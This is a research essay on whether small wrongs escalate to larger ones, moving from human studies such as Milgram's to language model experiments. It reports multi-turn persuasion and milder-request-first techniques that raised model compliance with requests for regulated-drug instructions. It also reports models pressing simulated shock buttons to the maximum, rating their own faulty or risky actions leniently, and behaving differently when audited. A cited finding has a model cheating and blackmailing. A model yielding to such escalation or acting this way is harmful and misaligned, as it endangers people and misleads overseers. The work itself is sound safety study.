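An experiment from 1969 closely resembled Milgram's. J. Merrill Carlsmith, who had run the one-dollar experiment with Festinger, and Alan Gross had students give a learner what they thought were electric shocks, while a control group sounded a buzzer. The learner then asked both groups to help with a campaign to save California's redwood trees. Three quarters of those who had given shocks agreed, compared with a quarter of the control group. So hurting someone made people more willing to do good, at least when the chance came up straight away. But it also made them more compliant, so a guilty teacher in Milgram's experiment might have been more likely to obey the scientist's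 next request to give a shock.

The best-known experiment on licensing had people write about themselves using either flattering words, such as "kind", or unflattering ones, such as "selfish". Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who used the flattering words then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, while those who used the unflattering words gave $5.30. Irene Blanken and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three attempts. When they combined 91 studies of licensing in 2015, they found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, so the true effect is probably smaller.

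Licensing could still matter at the shock panel, because teachers often objected and could be proud of having done so. A teacher who had told the experimenter that the shocks were wrong may have felt he had done his part and pressed the next switch with less guilt. Milgram also described teachers who tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the choices. If small kindnesses like this eased a teacher's guilt, cleansing would have helped him continue.

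#### Which way people go

Whether people repeat a wrong or make up for it seems to depend first on whether they see it as wrong and as their own doing. Guilt gives people a reason to make amends, which they lack if they have excused the act or never noticed that it was wrong. Theories of self-justification and cleansing start from the same discomfort but differ on what people do about it.

Whether a wrong leads to a larger one may also depend on whether the person can make up for it. Jarrett reports that Martens and Kosloff think killing may be especially likely to escalate because a killer can't undo it or make amends to the victim. If that is right, Milgram's teachers should have been more inclined than killers to make amends, at least until the learner fell silent, because they could stop or go and see how he was.

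A third influence is how people think about what they did. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz found in 2012 that people who recalled a recent act tended to compensate for it, while those who recalled a distant one tended to act in keeping with it. They suggest that people remember a recent act in concrete detail but see a distant one as a sign of what sort of person they are. A teacher's last shock was seconds old, so by this reasoning he should have wanted to make up for it. After months in a job that involves hurting people, the same man might think of himself as someone who does that work.

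### From discrimination to killing

Ervin Staub, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, made the best-known historical claim about escalation in *The Roots of Evil* (1989). He compared the Holocaust with the Armenian genocide, the Khmer Rouge killings in Cambodia and the disappearances in Argentina, and argued that societies move toward mass killing along a *continuum of destruction* that begins with insults and discrimination. People who harm a group come to see its members as less valuable, partly because they want to believe that victims deserve what happens to them, and this makes greater harm possible.

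In Staub's account, laws, institutions and bystanders change along the way, in addition to the perpetrators' self-justification. If nobody objects to the first measures, the perpetrators learn that they can go further, and the bystanders get used to doing nothing. Different people may also take the last steps. A young policeman who joins once the persecution is well under way has no earlier acts of his own to defend, though he has grown up among people who do.

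After Greece's military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 fell, the Greek psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros interviewed 16 former soldiers of its military police, which had tortured political prisoners, and examined testimony from their trials. The soldiers had become torturers gradually. They first brought prisoners food, then stood guard where they could watch others torture prisoners, then joined in group beatings, and only later tortured prisoners themselves.

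The soldiers spent much of the early part watching, so they could get used to torture without having done anything they needed to excuse. This is a difficulty for the self-justification explanation. There were also other influences on them. The army chose recruits partly for their families' anticommunist politics, officers beat and humiliated them in training, and they had good reason to fear what would happen if they refused. With all these influences present, the graded steps may have mattered a lot or hardly at all.

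Littman and Paluck propose that members of violent organizations identify more strongly with the group after hurting people on its behalf. Maitner (2007) reports experimental evidence for a related step. When researchers changed how justified people thought their own group's aggression was, support for further aggression changed too. This is good evidence that a justification can lead to more aggression, but the researchers supplied the justification, so participants didn't have to come up with one for something they had done themselves.

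#### What case histories can show

Interviews and trial records cover acts that no researcher could ask participants to commit, over months or years instead of an hour. They can show that a gradual path existed and what it was like. A soldier at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq where guards abused detainees, described seeing something worse each day and finding that the day before now seemed "not so bad". Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics program at the University of Texas, quotes her as an example of gradual decline, but she was describing a contrast between things she had seen, not things she had done.

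Such accounts are much weaker evidence about causes. Most come from people looking back, often with a reputation or a prison sentence at stake. "I was drawn in little by little" is easier to forgive than "I was willing from the start", and after years of self-justification a person could say it sincerely.

They also begin with people who went on to serious wrongdoing. An embezzler may well remember starting with office stationery, but thousands of clerks who never took anything else could also remember taking stationery. In one survey that Welsh and colleagues cite, nearly three quarters of employees had seen a coworker do something unethical or illegal in the past year. Most of those lapses can't have led to a major fraud. To find out whether small wrongs raise the risk of larger ones, researchers would have to follow people who committed small wrongs and people who didn't, and count how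 many in each group went on to something serious.

Some atrocities also began abruptly for those who carried them out. In July 1942, German commanders ordered Reserve Police Battalion 101, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg, to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. The battalion's commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 stepped forward at first, though more dropped out once the shooting began. By the end of the day the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. Few of these men had worked up to killing by small steps of their own, although, as Staub could point out, Germany as a country had been moving along his continuum for nine years by then.

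The policemen at Józefów are the closest example in this history of a group that received the severe order first, and most of them obeyed it. But they were serving a murderous government in wartime, so their obedience is weak evidence about volunteers in New Haven. Haritos-Fatouros had no such group. The Greek army did not order some recruits to torture on their first day and lead others to it gradually, so nobody can tell how many of the men she interviewed needed gradual steps before they would torture.

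## Language models under gradual escalation

Researchers can put a language model through the same scene hundreds of times and edit what it reads about its own earlier behavior. This should make it easier to find out what gradual steps contribute than it is with historical events, at least for models. *Multi-turn escalation* is a conversation in which requests to a model gradually become more objectionable. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, cite several studies in which models refused requests in a single exchange but gave in during extended conversations. But a long conversation differs from a short one in many ways, so such results don't show that the small steps are responsible.

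### A milder request first

The largest experiment on this question had only two steps. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven persuasion techniques on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In every conversation, the researchers asked for instructions for making one of six regulated substances. For each technique, they wrote one prompt that used it and a matched prompt that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times for every combination of model and substance, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

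Across all seven techniques, compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. The technique closest to Milgram's procedure was to make a milder, related request first. After answering it, the model complied with the real request 83 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent when that request came alone. This difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38, more than twice the 0.17 that reviewers of research on the human foot-in-the-door effect found under the best conditions.

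That comparison makes the technique look somewhat more effective than it is, because Meincke and colleagues had first run a pilot to choose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. Responses to such requests are the easiest to change. A model that almost always refuses a request might refuse it just as often after a milder one.

The evidence is also narrow. The 18,000 conversations about the milder request cover only three models and six substances, with the same pair of prompts throughout. Repeating a prompt 500 times gives a precise compliance rate for that prompt but doesn't show what a different wording would do. Meincke and colleagues similarly warn against ranking the techniques by their results. However, compliance rose for every technique on every model, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant.

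An earlier experiment by much the same team, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found larger effects on an older model that does not reason before answering.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Conversations | 28,000 | 126,000 |
| Compliance without and with persuasion, all seven techniques | 33.3% and 72.0% | 35.3% and 51.3% |
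| Compliance without and with a milder request first | 19% and 100% | 47% and 83% |

For the 2025 figures in the last row, the objectionable request was to insult the user, which few people would mind a model doing when asked, and the milder one was to use a gentler insult. Meincke and colleagues give the rate without the milder request as 19 percent in one place and 10 percent in another, but the increase is very large either way. The smaller increase in 2026 doesn't show how much models have improved, because the requests also changed.

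#### What the direct request leaves out

In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control conversation contains only the final request. In the other conversation, the model first answers a milder request, so its context also contains a page of chemistry in its own style when the final request arrives. The two groups therefore differ in more than an earlier act of compliance, because that page establishes the topic and provides a template for the next answer.

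Details of wording can matter as much as the persuasion techniques. Compliance with the matched prompts without persuasion ranged from 19 to 57 percent, depending on which technique they were written to match. This range of 38 percentage points comes from incidental differences, such as whether the prompt sets a scene, and is slightly larger than the 36-point effect of the milder request.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on nine recent models. Answering a harmless question first made all nine less likely to comply with the later request, so models don't become more compliant just because they have already said yes to something. The milder request probably worked because it was close to the real one. In the yard-sign experiment with people, even an unrelated petition worked.

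The same experiments tested the opposite order, in which the model refuses a large request and then gets a smaller version of it. On Claude Opus 5, compliance with the smaller request rose from 29.3 to 65.8 percent. It also rose on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but fell by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5.

Opus 5's compliance thus rose after it refused a request by about as much as compliance rose in the other study after models granted one. Opus 5 had no wrongdoing to justify or stay consistent with. Higher compliance after an earlier request is therefore weak evidence that complying with the earlier request changed the model's behavior. The results for Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both studies, fit that explanation better. It complied more often after complying and less often after refusing, as expected of a model that tends to stick to its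 previous answer. However, the two studies used different requests, and the Opus models did not follow this pattern.

### Models at a shock panel

Researchers have also tried to reproduce Milgram's experiment. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher and colleagues tested how well a model could imitate a range of human participants. They reported that 75 of 100 simulated participants went to 450 volts, and that disobedience jumped at 300 volts, when the learner pounds on the wall. Pihlakas and Dagohoy note that the model Aher and colleagues used predates modern safety training.

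Pihlakas and Dagohoy made the model itself the teacher. They wrote fixed lines for the experimenter and learner and gave the model 12 numbered shock buttons. The learner barely notices the first two shocks, flinches at the next two and then starts to say "ouch". At buttons 7 and 8 he calls the shock very painful, at 9 and 10 he begs to stop the experiment, and after 11 he no longer responds. The model had to begin each reply with one set word to press a button or another to refuse, and could then add a comment.

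The experimenter had five prods to use when the model refused. At each new refusal he continued from where he had left off, so a model that kept objecting used up the prods, and the session ended when it refused after the fifth. Milgram's experimenter instead went back to the first prod when a teacher balked again.

They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and varied three things:

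- Whether the model's comments stayed in the conversation history, or only its record of pressing and refusing
- Whether the program inserted every second press into the history as if the model had made it
- Whether the last prod told the model that it had no other choice or threatened to shut it down

These gave eight conditions. Each model was run 30 times in each condition, for a total of 2,640 runs. The table shows how many of the 330 runs in each condition reached the last button.

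| | No shutdown threat | Shutdown threat |
|---|---|---|
| Comments kept, model makes every press | 65 | 61 |
| Comments kept, every second press inserted | 101 | 103 |
| Comments removed, model makes every press | 105 | 110 |
| Comments removed, every second press inserted | 123 | 132 |

In the condition closest to Milgram's, 65 runs finished, or about 20 percent. In his 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men finished. The researchers wrote the teacher's lines in the opening exchange and put them in the history as the model's own, which is a difference from Milgram's experiment that could matter. The shutdown threat, which has no counterpart in his experiment, made very little difference.

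In their abstract, Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models "reached or approached the final shock level before refusing". This is a fair description of each model's most obedient run. In the condition closest to Milgram's, nine of the 11 models pressed button 10 or higher in at least one of their 30 runs. But the average run ended at about button 7, before the learner had asked to stop, and four out of five runs never reached the last button.

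#### Differences between models

The average also hides how much the models differed.

| Model | Runs that reached the last button, comments kept (of 30) | Average last button, comments kept | Runs that reached the last button, comments removed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 11.9 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 10.8 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n | 15 | 10.4 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 9.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
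| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 8.2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

*(No shutdown threat and no inserted presses.)*

Three models account for 63 of the 65 finished runs, and six models never finished in this condition. The three obedient models are all fairly small, but so are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which never finished, so size alone can't explain the difference. Kimi-K2.5 did not reach the last button in any of the eight conditions. Hardly any of these models finished at a rate near 20 percent, and a different set of 11 models could easily have produced an overall rate of 5 or 60 percent.

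Prods seem to have contributed little to most of the finished runs. Judging by the average number of prods, Gemma's 15 finished runs needed none, and gpt-oss-20B's 20 needed only about nine in total. LFM2 was the exception, with about two prods per finished run. For most of the models, the first refusal was usually final, whereas Milgram's teachers often continued after a prod.

In 29 of 30 runs, MiniMax-M2.5 refused by the fifth button, and usually at the first or second. In the remaining run, it pressed all 12 buttons without refusing. One run is too few to support a general conclusion, but it shows that a model that usually refuses early does not always do so.

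#### Identical teachers

Thirty runs of one model all start from the same program, so they don't differ in character as people do. This gives models an advantage over human subjects, because differences in character may explain why Milgram's teachers refused less often toward the end of the panel.

Gemma refused in 15 of its 30 runs, at some point between button 7 and button 11, and held out against all five prods. In the other 15 it never refused. The average refusal came just before button 10, and the learner first begs to stop after button 9, so his plea looks like a breakpoint. Whenever Gemma pressed button 11, it also pressed button 12, even though the learner had just stopped responding.

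The human results at 150 volts look much the same. The departure of more reluctant teachers might explain the human pattern, but it can't explain Gemma's. Gemma's pattern could arise even if pressing the buttons didn't make the model more obedient. If Gemma has about an even chance of refusing when the learner complains of pain or begs to stop, and almost no chance later, about half its runs will get past those points by luck and then finish.

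### Comments and inserted presses

Removing the model's comments from its history raised the number of finished runs from 65 to 105. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma account for 33 of the 40 additional runs. DeepSeek went from finishing no runs to finishing 18 of 30, a difference too large to be due to chance. The model had as many opportunities to refuse as before, so something about the shorter history must have made it more obedient. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think a model is better able to act on its earlier hesitation if it can read it, and recommend that developers keep such comments when they shorten a history to save money.

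Inserting presses raised the number of finished runs from 65 to 101, but the reason is unclear. The program inserted the press for every odd-numbered button, so the model had six chances to refuse instead of twelve. That alone could explain the increase, though a model might also be more willing to continue when its history contains presses it never chose to make.

A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that a model presses each button with the same probability *p*. The model then finishes with probability *p*<sup>12</sup> if it makes every decision and *p*<sup>6</sup> if it makes half of them, so the second finishing rate is the square root of the first. Gemma's rate would rise from 50 percent to about 71 percent, or 21 of 30 runs. The same calculation for all 11 models gives a total of about 86 finished runs, compared with the actual 101.

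Fewer chances to refuse could therefore explain more than half of the increase. The calculation also can't predict any increase for the six models that had never finished, and two of these, Qwen and DeepSeek, contributed 10 of the remaining 15 runs. But the models probably didn't refuse at the same rate throughout. The learner's reaction changes only after odd-numbered buttons, so the model still had to decide at every point where he had just become more distressed. If those are the points at which models refuse, skipping the other decisions should matter less than the calculation assumes, and more of the increase could be due to the inserted presses. The researchers could have settled this by having another teacher press the odd-numbered buttons, so that the model heard the same reactions and made the same six decisions with no false presses in its own record.

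#### Refusals that did not count

In the condition closest to Milgram's, nearly 40 percent of the replies from the two gpt-oss models were in the wrong format, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of these were refusals. The program discarded each invalid reply, left it out of the conversation history and asked again. It ended the run only after ten invalid replies to the same request.

This procedure can turn a reluctant model into an obedient one. A model that refused in the wrong format on four out of five attempts, and pressed the button on the rest, would have an 89 percent chance of pressing it within ten attempts. The human equivalent would be an experimenter who pretends not to hear a teacher's "no" until he gets a "yes". Some of gpt-oss-20B's 20 finished runs may have happened this way, so the 65 may overstate how willing the models were. Pihlakas and Dagohoy acknowledge that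 someone still needs to check whether the invalid replies were refusals.

They also ran no significance tests and turned off content filtering, which a company might use in a real product to block some of these exchanges. None of the 11 models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

### The 79 percent figure

A team that included Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, found much more obedience. In an interview with Calcalist, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ben-Zion describes giving several AI agents the role of Milgram's teacher, with a supposedly real learner in the next room and shocks that rose to 450 volts. The agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions, included two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. Of 80 runs, 79 percent reached 450 volts.

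This is about four times the rate in the closest condition of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study, but the two figures are hard to compare because the models were different and Ben-Zion gives only a combined figure. With 20 runs for each of four models, for instance, 79 percent could mean that they all finished about four times out of five, or that three always finished and the fourth hardly ever did. The results from the 12-button panel suggest that such a split is quite possible.

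If an agent refused because it was an AI, Ben-Zion's team told it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion says, correctly, that they did not tell it what to decide, but the instruction set aside the agent's reason for refusing and invited it to treat the situation as make-believe. He does not say how many of the runs that reached 450 volts had started with such a refusal.

Afterwards, the team asked the agents to judge what they had done. They consistently rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the agents understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The ratings show that the agents could tell a worse shock from a milder one, so they had not lost track of where they were on the scale. The ratings are weaker evidence of what the agents thought of each shock at the time, because a person who had just acted in a play about Milgram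 would rank the shocks in the same order.

In another study that Ben-Zion describes, agents were significantly more likely to carry out a risky request if the user had earlier expressed severe distress, even when an unrelated conversation came between the two. The agents had not complied with any harmful request before the risky one. A conversation can evidently make a model more compliant even when the model's own actions have not escalated.

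### Controls the shock studies lack

Neither shock study includes a condition in which the first request is for the strongest shock. If a model pressed the last button as often in that condition as it does after working up to it, the gradual series would not be what made it obey. Doliński and Grzyb ran this comparison with people, using a single shock of 150 volts. With a model, the comparison would be inexpensive to run and could use the strongest shock on the panel, because it would put nobody under stress. Meincke and colleagues did include a direct request, so their experiment is better evidence that an earlier step matters, but they used only one earlier step.

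In the shock studies, the model can also always see its past actions, including in all eight of Pihlakas and Dagohoy's conditions. They propose removing the record of earlier button presses in a future experiment and expect models to comply less as a result. Removing it is difficult because if the history keeps the learner's cries but not the presses, the model won't know why he is in pain. If the cries are left out too, their absence could explain any change in obedience.

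#### Whether the model takes the scene for fiction

Milgram's experiment is one of the most famous in psychology, so descriptions of it probably appear many times in any model's training data. Telling a model which experiment it is in can greatly change its behavior. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. When the instructions presented the task as routine, gpt-oss-120b never went along with the group. When the instructions named the experiment, it went along 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the group's. Naming the experiment had practically no effect on two Llama models.

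Both gpt-oss-120b and one of those Llama models also took part in the 12-button experiment. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that the models thought the shocks were or could have been real, and Ben-Zion says his team did not tell the agents they were in a simulation. But a model can recognize a well-known scene without being told, and its obedience would then show what it predicts Milgram's teacher would do.

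The shock studies could overstate or understate how readily a model would cause harm if it controlled something dangerous. Bose cites research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized a prompt as unreal, but refused more often when they inferred that someone was auditing them. This is less of a concern for Meincke and colleagues' results, because usable instructions for making a drug still work even if the model interprets the conversation as a game.

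Bose also found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120b. The result comes from one model and one questionnaire-style task, but it is a reason not to assume that everything that might keep a person giving shocks also affects a model.

#### Orders without steps

In both shock studies, the experimenter gives orders throughout, as Milgram's did, so neither study can separate the effect of his authority from the effect of the gradual series. Authority alone may matter a good deal. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations, AI agents of lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. Researchers could copy the condition in which Milgram's teachers chose the shock level themselves, and let the model pick any of the 12 buttons after each mistake. If it stayed near the bottom of the panel, its earlier presses would not be enough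 to make it escalate, and the orders to press higher buttons would be a more likely reason that it escalated in the shock studies.

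## Whether models justify themselves or continue a pattern

If earlier steps do make a model more likely to comply, self-justification may not be the reason. A model generates each part of its reply based on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so those replies could affect the next one in several ways.

The simplest explanation for continued compliance is *pattern continuation*. If the history contains ten replies that comply, the most likely next reply is one that also complies, whatever the replies were about. Pihlakas and Dagohoy favor a version of this explanation for their shock experiment. They suspect that models tend to repeat recent words, and that this tendency can override any processing of what the situation means.

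Earlier messages can also change how a model reads a request. A question about a toxic chemical looks more like coursework after a page of ordinary chemistry. Anyone who read that page first might take the question the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the page.

The explanation closest to Milgram's is that a model treats its earlier acts as commitments it has to defend. If so, it would judge those acts, and new requests like them, more leniently than if someone else had done the earlier acts.

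| Change to the conversation | Pattern continuation | Changed reading | Something like self-justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies comply with harmless requests in the same format | Still raises compliance | No effect | No effect, since the model has nothing to defend |
| The history attributes the earlier replies to another model | Little change | Little change | Less compliance |
| A new message makes clear that the request is not legitimate | Little change | Less compliance | Little change, or excuses for the earlier replies |
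| The user asks the model to judge the earlier replies | No clear prediction | Lenient, whoever wrote them | More lenient if they are its own |

These explanations are harder to distinguish than the table suggests. In most of the text that models learn from, people stand by what they have just said. A model that continues such text well will tend to produce a speaker who does the same, and self-justification would then be another pattern the model continues. Experiments can still show whether a model responds differently when the earlier acts were its own.

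The evidence for the simplest kind of pattern continuation is mixed. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite research in which models complied more often when the prompt contained more examples of harmful compliance that the models had not produced themselves. But nine recent models became less compliant after answering a harmless question, and Claude Opus 5 became more compliant after a refusal, so models don't just repeat the last kind of reply.

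### GPT-4o's opinion of Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 about the normal distribution, each in a separate conversation. The researchers then told it they were moving on to an unrelated task and asked it to rate Putin based on its broad knowledge rather than the essay.

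The essay still affected the ratings, which were 2.2 standard deviations higher after praise than after the unrelated essay, and 1.8 lower after criticism. Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are much larger than those in people. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the standard deviation here measures how much one model's ratings vary from run to run. People differ from one another far more, so the same shift in opinion would equal fewer standard deviations in a group of students.

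The second study, with 900 conversations, tested the effect of choice. In some conversations, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the rest, they demanded one kind.

| Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average | Told what to write | Given a choice |
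|---|---|---|
| After praising him | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| After an unrelated essay | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| After criticizing him | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the matching unrelated essays, essays of praise raised the ratings by 0.95 when the model had no choice and by 1.24 when it had one. Critical essays lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09. About three quarters of the shift therefore occurred without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part could be what they call a context window effect, in which positive text tends to lead to more positive text. They argue that such an effect would not depend on choice, and that the remaining quarter suggests a functional counterpart of the human self. They also had another model rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice.

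It is odd to call the effect of choice humanlike, since the 39-laboratory replication found no such effect in thousands of students. GPT-4o's behavior fit the textbook account of people better than the students' did. One possible reason is that its training data contained decades of articles reporting that free choice strengthens attitude change, and the model was reproducing what psychologists had written about people. The two versions of the request also differed in wording, and small changes in wording can affect a model's answers for no obvious reason.

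Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) also make this last objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times and varied who wrote the essay. The ratings moved toward the essay's position whether the model wrote it or the user supplied it, and in the second case the model had no action of its own to justify.

This considerably weakens the first study but does not affect the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. Showing that a supplied essay also shifts the ratings doesn't show that it shifts them as much as one the model wrote. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin may also seem to want agreement, which would change how the model reads the situation. Lehr and colleagues had told GPT-4o to disregard the essay partly to guard against this.

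Cummins and colleagues also argue that the context window can't be a rival explanation, since everything that affects a model's answer does so through it. They are right, but researchers can still ask which features of the context matter, and authorship is one of them. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also offered new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

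### Its own acts and somebody else's

Less dramatic tasks allow better comparisons of a model's own acts with another's. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. They left its first answer visible in some conversations and replaced it with "xx" in others.

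Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible. The gap disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, with rates of 31.3 and 33.2 percent. Neither simple repetition nor a changed reading easily explains why attributing the answer to another model removed its influence.

Sticking to a guess about latitude is very different from defending a wrongful act, though. The models in this research also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed, whereas a person determined to defend an answer would do the opposite.

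Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to Milgram's question because some of the actions they studied could do harm. They had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as a change to a computer program. Each action appeared either in a new conversation, where the user presented it, or in the model's own earlier turn. Models generally rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, although not every model did so in every test.

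In one test, a model rated code changes it had written. When it rated them in a new conversation, it scored a working change above a faulty one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when it rated a change in the same reply that produced it, mainly because it overrated the faulty changes. This looks like self-justification, since working changes don't need defending, but the working changes also had less room to rise because their scores were already high.

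Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. Average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, regardless of whom the prompt named as the author. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and often much weaker when the researchers had inserted another model's work into its turn. This fits poorly with simple pattern continuation, because the inserted work occupies the same place in the conversation as the model's own. The small effect of naming an author also seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, where attribution did matter. Perhaps an authorship label can separate a model from its earlier answer but can't make it treat unfamiliar text as its own.

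This result resembles self-justification more than any other so far. However, the models only judged what they had done, and nobody then asked them to do something worse. Research on human dissonance has the same gap. It is also unclear how far the leniency extends. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026) described it as still unknown whether models take more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones when they helped to produce both, and set out to test this with pairs of models that make risky decisions together.

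### A failing investment

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In half of the 2,000 runs, o4-mini made the first choice between the two divisions itself, and in the other half a predecessor had already made it. In both cases, o4-mini then split $20 million between the divisions.

| Average amount given to the division that received the first investment | Good results | Bad results |
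|---|---|---|
| o4-mini made the first choice | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor made the first choice | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

After bad results, o4-mini gave a division slightly less money if it had chosen that division itself, whereas Staw's students gave more. Both self-justification and pattern continuation should have led the model to favor the division it had already picked, so this result counts against both explanations.

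The test doesn't isolate the effect of responsibility. In the responsibility condition, Barkett and colleagues told o4-mini that senior managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have encouraged it to cut its losses. The task also comes from a famous experiment, and a model that recognized it might have known which answer business schools recommend.

In a second study, o4-mini advised an executive who had made the first investment. After bad results, it never supported his plan to put more money into the same division in 500 runs. In another 500 runs, it supported his plan to move the money elsewhere only 63 times. It seems to have disagreed with most of what the executive proposed, so the first result may not reflect good judgment.

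Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other settings. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2 percent of cases, compared with 46.2 percent when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the other setting, the prompt cast o4-mini as an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69 percent of the available money.

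This last result is weak evidence of a commitment to past acts, because the model had made no earlier decision and had only read that its character had. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, whatever he had done before. A change in how the model read the character is enough to explain the result, since the model was continuing a story about a man with a lot to lose.

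### When the objections disappear

In the 12-button shock experiment, models went further when a program deleted their comments from the history and left only the words for pressing and refusing. Across all conditions, models reached the last button in 470 of 1,320 runs with their comments deleted and in 330 of 1,320 runs with them kept. The change extended beyond the few models that finished often. In runs with no shutdown threat or inserted presses, seven of the 11 models went further on average without their comments, by up to four buttons. The other four stopped earlier, by about half a button at most.

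Pattern continuation easily explains this. With the comments removed, the model's side of the conversation is mostly one repeated word, and the most likely next reply is that word again. The comments break up the repetition. If they become more worried as the learner suffers, they also form their own pattern, which a refusal would naturally continue.

When DeepSeek-V3 refused, its first refusal came at around button 8 on average with its comments kept in its history, and around button 10 with them removed. Any comments it made before that refusal accompanied button presses, so these comments seem to have made DeepSeek more likely to refuse later.

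But deleting the comments could produce the same result by changing how a model reads the history. Without them, the history looks like the record of a teacher who has no concerns about a routine task. The comments may also have worked as notes. A model had to state its choice before commenting, so anything it wrote about the learner's pain could influence only later choices. Deleting the comments removed that influence, though the learner's cries stayed in the history.

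Self-justification could also explain the result, but only because it could explain almost any result here, so the finding does little to support this explanation. If the history contains no objections, the model appears to have hurt the learner willingly, which gives it more to justify. But a model that objected and continued anyway did what it had just called wrong, and it might need to justify that too.

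Two further versions of the experiment would help:

- **Neutral remarks:** The program replaces each objection with a remark of the same length about something else. If this reduces obedience as much as the objections do, breaking up the repetition is what matters.
- **A bystander's objections:** The program moves the objections from the model to another character in the room. If they work equally well there, their content matters, and not the model's commitment to its own words.

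### Experiments that are impossible with people

Models differ from Milgram's teachers in ways that weaken the comparison but make the question easier to study. For one, researchers can explain the results for models without assuming that a model feels any discomfort. Lehr and colleagues say that their findings do not suggest that GPT-4o is conscious or experiences dissonance as people do.

Models may have something comparable to the discomfort that leads people to justify themselves. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite research that found internal representations of emotion concepts in a model, and activating the one for desperation made the model more likely to cheat and blackmail. Researchers could look for a similar representation that becomes active after a model does something it rates as wrong, and check whether suppressing it changes what the model does next.

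Researchers can also edit a model's record of its past. Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two latitudes, then hid its answer so that it had no record of having chosen. A person would remember the answer and confidence level they had stated, and Milgram could not make a teacher forget giving twenty shocks or remember giving twenty that someone else had given.

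A researcher can also save a conversation at any point, such as just before button 9, and have the same model continue it a hundred times from there. Unlike in Milgram's laboratory, no reluctant participants have dropped out by that point.

Together, editing and restarting would allow a direct test of self-justification. The researcher would save real conversations just before button 9 and prepare three versions of each:

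1. The model's own presses stay in the history.
2. The history attributes the same presses to an earlier teacher, and the model now takes over.
3. The history contains no presses, only a description of the learner's condition and how he came to be in it.

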